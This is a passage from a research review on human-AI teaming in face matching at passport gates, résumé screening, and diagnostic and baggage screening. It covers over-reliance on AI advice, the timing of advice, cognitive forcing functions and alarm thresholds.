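Such a rule would also catch some of the knives that screeners miss because of misplaced alarms, but only if the second check involves opening the bag, since a test for traces of explosives would not find a knife. Huegli and colleagues therefore want screeners to keep inspecting every image for weapons and for bombs that the system misses. The case for automated decision is strong, but tests by other groups would strengthen it, since researchers at one Swiss university took part in all these baggage experiments.

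### Labels on pairs of faces

At an automated passport gate, software converts the passport photograph and a live picture of the traveller into two lists of numbers and opens the gate if the lists are similar enough. An officer watches up to seven gates at once, handles travellers the software rejects, and is supposed to notice if it lets an impostor through. Under the European border agency's standard, the software should accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers.

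People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces. They make errors on 10% to 20% of pairs even with good photographs, so an officer who disagrees with the software is often wrong.

In *Human-computer interaction in face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments, each with 30 students who judged 210 pairs of faces. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The third experiment had three rounds. In the first round, students learned after each answer whether it was right, and wrong labels appeared only in the last round.

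| What the students did | Drop in accuracy from right to wrong labels, same person | Drop in accuracy from right to wrong labels, two people |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Checked the labels | 18 points | 22 points |
| Checked the labels after two rounds without wrong ones | 25 points | 39 points |

Even students who tried to ignore the labels could not do so completely, and wrong labels seem to have done more harm after a period of reliable ones. The 39-point figure is uncertain because the last round included only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so the figure depends on a single answer from each of 30 students.

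Pairs showing two different people stand for impostors. When students checked the labels, they recognised 70% of these pairs if the label was right, 69% if it was unresolved and 48% if it was wrong. Compared with unresolved labels, right labels barely helped students recognise these pairs, and wrong labels lowered the recognition rate by 21 percentage points.

Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested this idea with 376 volunteers. They rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that two faces belonged to the same person. Some saw no labels, some saw labels supposedly from a computer, and others saw labels supposedly from a person. Half the labels were wrong.

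The labels shifted volunteers' threshold for accepting a match. With a "same" label, they accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones, against 66% and 17% with a "different" label. Distraction should have lowered their *d*′, which was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, but these differences could be due to chance. It made no difference whether the labels supposedly came from a person or a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%).

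Moving the threshold would have been right if the labels had been reliable. The volunteers were wrong to move it because the labels were no better than chance, but nobody had told them this.

### Aided people and the algorithm alone

Real face-matching software is wrong far less often than these labels were. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes five experiments with more accurate advice. The participants were lay people recruited online for a small payment. Each judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 either alone or with a simulated algorithm's answers. Those who worked alone throughout did not improve in the second half.

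| Algorithm's accuracy | What was special about the condition | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Yes-or-no answers | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Answers with a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew only that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
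| 54.8% | Participants knew only that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5% | It made errors on pairs that people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | It made errors on pairs that people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The accurate algorithms improved people's scores by 7 to 10 points, a large effect, but in each of these conditions people with the algorithm still did worse than the algorithm alone. The 97.6% accurate version was wrong on 2 of the 84 pairs. Participants who saw its yes-or-no answers made about 14 errors on average, so at least 12 came from overriding a right answer, even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate it was.

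Participants could have used the similarity scores to see where to be careful, because the two wrong answers always had the most borderline scores. Those who saw the scores did slightly better than participants in the other experiment, but the difference was not significant.

The test with easy errors is the most discouraging for anyone who expects people to catch an algorithm's obvious mistakes. The algorithm was wrong on eight pairs, each of which at least 89% of people judge correctly on their own. A participant who corrected those eight and accepted everything else would have scored 100%. Participants averaged 82.9%, below the algorithm's own 90.5%, and they were less accurate on the eight easy pairs when they could see the algorithm's wrong answer.

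The 54.8% accurate algorithm did not measurably harm people's performance, even when they didn't know how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock infer that participants could sense its quality to some extent. A simpler possibility is that people follow an algorithm mainly when they would otherwise guess. Following this one would then not lower their accuracy, because a guess is right half the time and the algorithm was right slightly more often. An accurate algorithm would still clearly help them.

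Carragher and Hancock based the advice on a real algorithm, but it matched all 168 pairs correctly, so they had to invent its errors. In most of the experiments, they assigned these errors to the pairs for which its results were least certain.

In earlier work by White and colleagues, which Carragher and Hancock review, passport officers matched faces no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another of their studies, software picked out the eight faces in a database of millions that were most similar to a photograph, and participants had to say which, if any, showed the same person. Passport staff who used such software every day made errors on more than half of the trials, as did students. However, choosing among eight faces is harder than comparing two, and none of the experiments here tested working gate officers with a yes-or-no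 answer from software they knew well.

### Difficult pairs and changing accuracy

The difficulty of the face pairs affects how much damage bad advice can do. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people online and divided them into groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs, answering once before seeing the machine's suggestion and once after.

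| Machine's accuracy | Ordinary pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% to 80% | 58% to 65% |
| 50% | 69% to 66% | 55% to 56% |
| 5% | 64% to 61% | 54% to 38% |

People mostly resisted the machine that was nearly always wrong on ordinary pairs, but on hard pairs it lowered their scores by 16 points, more than twice as much as the best machine raised them. They rated accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful on hard pairs, though they could tell the difference on ordinary ones. Anyone who had noticed how often the worst machine was wrong could have scored 95% by reversing its answers.

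The reason for that loss matters more than its size, since no airport would install a machine that is wrong 95% of the time. People judge advice against what they can see for themselves, and on hard cases they can see little. The 50% accurate machine did little harm on either set, which fits the result for Carragher and Hancock's worst algorithm.

Some groups worked with a machine that began at 95% accuracy, fell to 50% and ended at 5%. On ordinary pairs, this lowered people's accuracy from 71% to 67% when they weren't told of the change. A notice that the machine had changed, without saying whether for better or worse, almost removed the loss (70% to 69%). With 20 people in each group, the difference between those two results could easily be due to chance, but such a notice would be an easy precaution when a hospital or airport updates its software.

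In face matching, lay people who trust an accurate algorithm more than themselves tend to gain more from it, but they also seem to accept more of its errors. On average, even they do worse than the algorithm alone. The minority who beat it tend to be people who were already good at matching faces.

### Averaging independent judgments

In all these face experiments, people saw the algorithm's answer before they made their final decision. In fusion, the person and the algorithm instead rate each pair separately, and a formula averages the two ratings. This resembles using AI as an independent second reader, except that no one has to settle disagreements. According to Carragher and Hancock, Phillips and colleagues showed in 2018 that fusion can be more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone.

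Signal detection theory explains how a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one. If the two make independent errors and the formula gives each the best weight, then

combined *d*′ = √(person's *d*′² + algorithm's *d*′²)

Participants who knew their algorithm was 92.9% accurate averaged a *d*′ of 1.70 when working alone, compared with 2.93 for the algorithm. Combining their judgments with the algorithm's could in theory have given a *d*′ of 3.39, or about 95% accuracy with a neutral threshold. When participants saw the algorithm's answers, they achieved a *d*′ of 2.28 and 84% accuracy.

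The gain from combining the two ratings depends on how independent their errors are. If the same bad lighting or change of hairstyle affected both ratings, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible *d*′ would be 2.94, hardly more than the algorithm's own. Showing people the algorithm's answer first makes this worse, because their ratings then partly repeat its errors. Averaging the two ratings then counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays.

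Hiding the answer does not guarantee independent judgments, since the person and the algorithm look at the same two photographs. Carragher and Hancock compared their algorithm with people who worked alone and found that pairs of the same person that the algorithm scored as less similar were also harder for people (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation was weaker for pairs of different people, at −0.27, with people doing worse on pairs the algorithm scored as more similar. Fusion may therefore help more with catching impostors than with recognising genuine travellers.

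Fusion also needs a human rating for every pair, and automatic gates are meant to spare officers that work. It suits a forensic examiner with weeks to spend on one comparison better than an officer with a queue. Carragher and Hancock add that staff would still need a way to stop an absurd result, such as a gate accepting a man on a woman's passport, because averaging might not prevent it.

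## Recruiters and résumé screening

Recruiters screening résumés, like baggage and passport officers, have a minute or less for most cases and pick out a few for a closer look, which for recruiters is an interview. Their choices are harder to check, though, because employers want different things from new staff. Even an employer that settles on a measure, such as how long people stay, can apply it only to the people it hired.

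This also affects the AI, because developers usually train it on what earlier recruiters and candidates did. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that such records don't separate whether the recruiter saw a candidate, whether the two sides were interested in each other, and whether the candidate could do the job. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) find in *Hiring as Exploration* that standard hiring algorithms also favour groups with a proven track record, so a firm that uses them learns little about anyone else. An algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates who might turn out unusually good did better on data from a large American firm, but success was measured by how many of its picks the firm hired, which again depends on the firm's own judgment.

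### How a better AI can reduce effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can make a recruiter's decisions worse, because it gives her less reason to read the résumé. In his model each candidate is either good or not, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the share of good candidates and *a* is the AI's precision, the probability that a candidate with this score is good is

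P = *p* *s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*p* *s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

An AI with *a* = 1 is useless, and higher values push P towards 0 or 1. The recruiter can follow the AI for free, or she can study the résumé. Studying it always gives the right answer but costs her C, where a right decision is worth 1 and C is less than ½. She therefore makes the effort only when the AI leaves enough doubt:

C < P < 1 − C

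Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, so that she studies a résumé when P is between 10% and 90%. The model then gives these results for two AIs:

| AI's own accuracy | Résumés she studies | Wrong decisions | Value per résumé, minus her effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.910 |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 0.935 |

With the better AI she makes more mistakes, because it is confident more often and she accepts its confident errors unread.

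The last column shows the main reason not to treat this as a failure, which is that the recruiter saves more in effort than she loses in accuracy. In this model, a more precise AI never leaves her worse off by her own measure. Her employer has grounds for complaint only if a bad decision harms it more than it harms her. That is often true, and certainly true of a missed cancer, but paying recruiters more for accuracy may be a better remedy than buying a less precise AI.

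The model also assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, so the recruiter is most accurate with either a perfect AI or a useless one. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expects the same tension in a more realistic version. But the recruiters he hired to test the idea were right only 72% of the time without AI, so studying a résumé did not guarantee the right answer.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

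Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, all with at least a year's experience, at their usual rates (about $40 an hour on average) plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had to judge 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer.

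One group of recruiters had no AI, and the others knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The recruiters judged four applicants alone and eight with AI, if they had it, and learned each time whether they had been right. The main results come from the other 32 applicants, for whom the recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

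| AI | Agreed with it | Right decisions | Score out of 10, counting confidence | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters clearly followed the more accurate AIs more often and spent longer on each résumé with the 75% AI than with the 85% one. The headline finding, that the worse AI led to better decisions, is much less secure. The difference was one percentage point for the decision to interview or not, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). It was borderline for the score that counts confidence (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance.

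The times also don't quite fit the title's image of recruiters falling asleep, since those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI stood out by taking ten seconds longer, but they didn't open significantly more sections of each application. On both measures, recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, although a popular account by Ethan Mollick says they made worse decisions.

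Dell'Acqua writes that experienced recruiters got most of the benefit from the weaker (75%) AI. But only 49 recruiters, about 12 in each group, counted as less experienced, and chance could easily produce the gap between the two levels of experience. He also writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, yet their advantage over the group without AI was nearly the same in the first 16 scored résumés as in the last 16.

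Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment and would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one. Recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate on its own were right 74% of the time. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who knew that it was almost never wrong, overrode about 15% of its recommendations.

The agreement and accuracy figures support him, implying that recruiters with the 85% AI made about 18 mistakes per hundred résumés by overriding right advice and only 7 by following wrong advice. This calculation is rough. Applied to the 75% AI, it implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong advice, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time when working alone. Still, under-reliance seems to have caused more mistakes than inattention did among recruiters with the better AI.

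Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to the praise rather than the numbers. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

### Advice that favours a racial group

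Employers often keep a person in the process to catch an AI's prejudices as well as its errors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people catch these prejudices, using 528 participants and simulated AI advice. Each participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention.

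Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then completed three more rounds, in random order, with AI that was neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences that real language models had shown when ranking similar résumés. The sixteen occupations were either high-status, such as nurse practitioner, or low-status, such as housekeeper. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates and one from the other group, rather than the reverse.

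| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| The other group about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Always White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always the other group | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the AI's preferences almost exactly, and when it was completely biased, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

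The design makes that figure look somewhat worse than it is. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so they were effectively deciding which of four similar candidates to leave out. At 90%, about 95% of the candidates in the AI's preferred group get through, compared with about 55% in the other group. That is a serious disparity, but it arose where people had little reason of their own to prefer one candidate over another. The experiment doesn't show that they would have passed over a clearly better candidate because the AI preferred someone else.

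Half the participants took an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training, before choosing. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their speed indicates how closely they associate a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test first increased selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by up to 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single comparison was. People's test scores did not predict their choices, and the shift was not limited to cases where the advice was biased. The test may just have reminded people of stereotypes, and the result is weak evidence that such training helps people resist an AI.

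People with a low opinion of the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. For high-status jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI always recommended the other group. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a complete bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar prejudice more easily. These comparisons were exploratory, but they agree with the earlier evidence that what people say about an AI does not reliably show how much they rely on it.

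The participants were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, but they were not a sample of recruiters. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) gives the impression that they were.

### Professionals and biased advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Those in human resources chose whom to hire from twelve pairs of real applicants, and their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done correctly in five minutes. Some had no AI. Others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that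 strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was and what it might do.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they also overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews, some said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, which may partly explain these results. The discriminatory AI, a generic hiring system, was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85%), so anyone paid by results had a reason to follow it.

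The AI's advice probably had less influence than in the American experiment. A summary of the same project by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI. Their pay depended on the result, and they had more information about the applicants, who differed in education, income and interview score.

### Overrides in real hiring

The best-known field study of managers overriding a hiring algorithm covered 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires in jobs such as call-centre work. Carrier Management (2015) describes the study, and the economist Mitchell Hoffman, one of the researchers, discusses its results in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*. Applicants took a test, and an algorithm turned their answers into a colour-coded recommendation, with green for the most promising. New staff stayed longer after companies introduced the test,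 but managers who often hired against its recommendations tended to get people who left sooner. The pattern did not hold for every manager. Managers who often overrode the algorithm may also have had less attractive jobs to fill, and how long people stay in a job is only a rough sign of how well they do it.

Field studies from 2026 show more about how recruiters use AI than about whether they are right to override it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters skipped the list for 37% of vacancies and searched the database themselves. For the rest, they looked at the list and then searched for more candidates.

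The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted both at the same rate. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the AI's list and 0.85 when they used it. When they used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they chose from it and 0.88 for those they found by searching afterwards.

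Recruiters therefore corrected part of the AI's imbalance, even though the system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers' suggestion that seeing the list made recruiters' own searches more balanced is less certain. Recruiters chose when to skip the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill, and the vacancies where they skipped it may have attracted different candidates anyway. The ratio also compares contacts with everyone in the database rather than with people qualified for the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so it is unknown whether the recruiters' changes produced better staff.

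Human judgment is also not a neutral standard for evaluating the AI. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's in a field experiment on job interviews.

A recruiter can override the AI only on cases they look at, so one who never opens the rejected applications will have a very low override rate, whether or not the AI is right about them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Nearly all felt that they made the decisions themselves, but one said she had no need to double-check the candidates her software filtered out, and another moved AI-approved candidates to interview "almost blindly". Several also let AI write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, or summarise the interviews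 for the hiring manager. The study can't show how common these habits are, because the sample is small and 560 invitations produced only 19 of the interviews.

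## Timing of advice, alarm thresholds and checking steps

Some recruiters move AI-approved candidates to interview after barely reading their applications, because nothing in the software stops them. An employer could hide the AI's verdict until the recruiter has read the application, or require a written reason before the recruiter accepts it. Hospitals and airports face similar choices, and they also decide how suspicious a case must look before an alarm sounds. Measures that protect people from wrong advice tend to slow their work or make them miss out on some correct advice.

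### Advice before or after the first decision

Professionals may anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first, as the pathology experts did. If they decide first, they may anchor on their own view, because changing it means reopening a finished case and admitting a mistake.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the output and could then change them. The second and third rows of the table cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

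| | AI shown with the image | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |

Deciding first made the radiologists slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at using right advice, so overall accuracy barely differed. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, more often than either group.

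The radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about one in twenty of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also rated the advice as less useful. When a finding needed urgent care, the order made little difference. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged findings when they saw the AI's advice at once and 65% when they decided first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps they looked harder when a mistake could kill the animal, but the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, and the groups were small.

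Doctors changed their minds more readily in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who diagnosed first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

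Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 seconds when the AI went first. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions widened the gap from 57 to 92 seconds.

When the doctor went first, the AI also seems to have anchored on the diagnoses the doctor typed into the chat, which could not have happened in the veterinary study. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A list that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is of little use as a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes chatbot instructions that let the doctor hold back her assessment until the AI has finished its own. Software that analyses only the mammogram or the suitcase avoids the problem because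 it never receives the screener's opinion.

Other experiments gave mixed results on which order makes people follow the AI more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more than those who worked alongside it throughout, who were no less accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays also answered before they saw any advice. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points. The Milan mammography experiment found similar bias whether the advice came first or second.

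The form of the advice may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The veterinary radiologists got a flag and a percentage, which gave them no reason to abandon a considered opinion, whereas the language models supplied evidence and arguments. But the studies also differ in their tasks and participants, and none involved screening at real prevalence. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is a sensible precaution against wrong advice, as long as the professional then takes any disagreement with the AI seriously.

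### Making people think before they accept advice

Asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment and makes a person reason about the case. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

The best-known test with AI is reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed answers from 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and sometimes with a confidence level. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion,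 wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it, depending on the design. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other figures, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
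| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. For the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

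People also seem to have benefited less from right advice, which would explain why their overall accuracy did not improve. This would matter more with a better AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people's gains on wrong advice and losses on right advice stayed the same, the forcing designs would lower their accuracy by about 4 points. People might behave differently with such an AI, and the 5-point loss on right advice is a rough figure that the researchers did not test. But a hospital with a very accurate AI cannot assume that reducing over-reliance will reduce mistakes.

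Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the other designs. They also trusted the AI slightly less with the forcing designs and were slightly less willing to use it again, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose software by its radiologists' preferences might choose badly.

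The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of correct full decisions from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed mental effort more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half, where the change was not significant. But both halves improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient, so the evidence for a real difference between them is modest. The half who enjoyed mental effort more also trusted the forcing designs less, while the other half rated both kinds of design about equally.

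Professionals may react differently, since radiologists have their own habits for reading images. The veterinary study tested the decide-first step on specialists and found the same tradeoff, with specialists accepting less bad advice but also less good advice. The step added no measurable time in that study, but other steps would. Radiologists in the Stockholm experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took an average of 21 seconds to decide on a mammogram without AI, so a 30-second wait would more than double the time for each woman.

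Buçinca and colleagues suggest using checking steps only in the few cases where they are likely to change the decision for the better. Noti and Chen (2022) took a related approach in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, building a system that gave advice only when it predicted that the advice would help. In a large experiment, people using it made significantly better decisions than people who always got advice. In screening, this approach would need a separate signal for "no advice". Otherwise a baggage officer could not tell whether the software had found nothing or had withheld advice.

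### Dismissed alarms and trusted silence

Safety engineers usually set alarm thresholds low because missing a danger is so harmful. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that low thresholds are a common cause of the cry-wolf effect.

The AI examined 10,000 women, 60 of whom had cancer. A hospital could change the AI's alarm threshold without changing how well it distinguishes women with cancer from women without it (a *d*′ of 2.93). The middle row of the table shows the original threshold, and the signal detection formulas give the other two rows.

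| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Flags that are correct | Cancer among unflagged women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 994 | 5% | 1 in about 3,000 |
| Original | 54 | 497 | 10% | 1 in about 1,600 |
| High | 44 | 99 | 31% | 1 in about 600 |

The low threshold is likely to strengthen the cry-wolf effect. The high threshold produces flags that deserve a reader's attention, but it leaves 16 women with cancer unflagged. The reader will learn little about these misses from experience, because more than 99.8% of unflagged women still don't have cancer.

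Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how people respond both to an alarm and to its silence. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The students practised with the alarm and saw a table of its exact error rates. When only 10% of alarms were true, the students eventually acted on about 16% of them, and when 70% or more were true, they acted on nearly all. When silence was most reliable as a sign that a container was sound, every student trusted it almost completely. Many began to doubt it only when faults were so common that more than half of the containers that raised no alarm were faulty.

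Ignoring the alarms was the students' best way to score, because most alarms were false and each kind of decision earned or lost the same number of points. That strategy would not suit baggage officers, for whom the two kinds of error have very unequal consequences. The students also had no way to check an alarm. When Manzey and colleagues let other participants check alarms in later experiments, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload changed that result. Screeners can always check the image, but they may be too busy to do it well.

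The Stockholm radiologists changed their readings mainly when the AI flagged nothing. With its results on the screen, the two readers changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only 6 from clear to suspicious. Of the 168, 57 were for women who had cancer. The signs the readers most often dismissed included architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue. Some readings would have changed the second time even without AI. The radiologists also took 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21.

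A higher threshold can nevertheless reduce how many targets the person and the machine miss together. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested four alarm designs on participants who were also doing another task. A two-level alarm with a high threshold led to the fewest joint misses, although it missed more targets by itself than the other designs. People evidently made up for this by taking its alarms more seriously or by checking for targets when it stayed silent. That may not happen where targets are as rare as cancers in screening, because there is almost never a target when the alarm is silent.

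Clinics have to find a workable alert threshold by trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software that Penda, a clinic operator, introduced to mark clinicians' notes green, yellow or red. When the threshold was too low, alerts became so frequent that clinicians might have begun to ignore them. Many of the alerts were about details missing from patients' histories. These were reasonable, but acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so the developers chose a more lenient threshold.

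### Graded alarms and displayed confidence

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several warning levels instead of being only on or off. A false amber warning may seem less like an error than a false red one, so people should have less reason to start ignoring the alarms.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared two-level and graded alarms using images of baggage at a simulated subway checkpoint. The two-level alarm labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The software was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of bags, depending on the group. With the two-level alarm, people's sensitivity (*d*′) rose steadily with the software's accuracy and exceeded the software's own by about 70%, 41% and 11%, respectively. With the graded alarm, people's *d*′ peaked at 80% accuracy and fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below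 the software's 2.56.

Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less accurate software and two-level alarms suit more accurate software. The experiment supports only the second claim, because the two designs did not differ significantly when the software was 70% or 80% accurate. Even that claim needs a larger test. The experiment had only 18 participants, all graduate students, with six at each level of software accuracy, and 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the software, which makes people look better in comparison with the software.

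The fall at 90% is puzzling because the extra levels still carried useful information. By design, about 2 in 9 bags marked "Possible safe" contained a forbidden item, compared with 1 in 57 marked "Safe". A perfect decision-maker would have searched the "Possible safe" bags more carefully and done at least as well as with two levels. Zhou suggests that the additional messages caused confusion and stress. If so, the students had trouble using the levels in the nine seconds they had for each bag, and practice might help.

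Displaying a percentage gives more detail than a flag, but it does not cancel the flag's effect. The veterinary software showed its confidence in every finding and added a red triangle at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 48% of findings with a confidence of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those just below 60%, a gap of 28 percentage points. Among radiologists who decided first, the figures were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. The AI's confidence was almost the same on either side of the cut-off, so the choice of 60% influenced the diagnoses, and the triangle seems to have added roughly 13 points to the gap.

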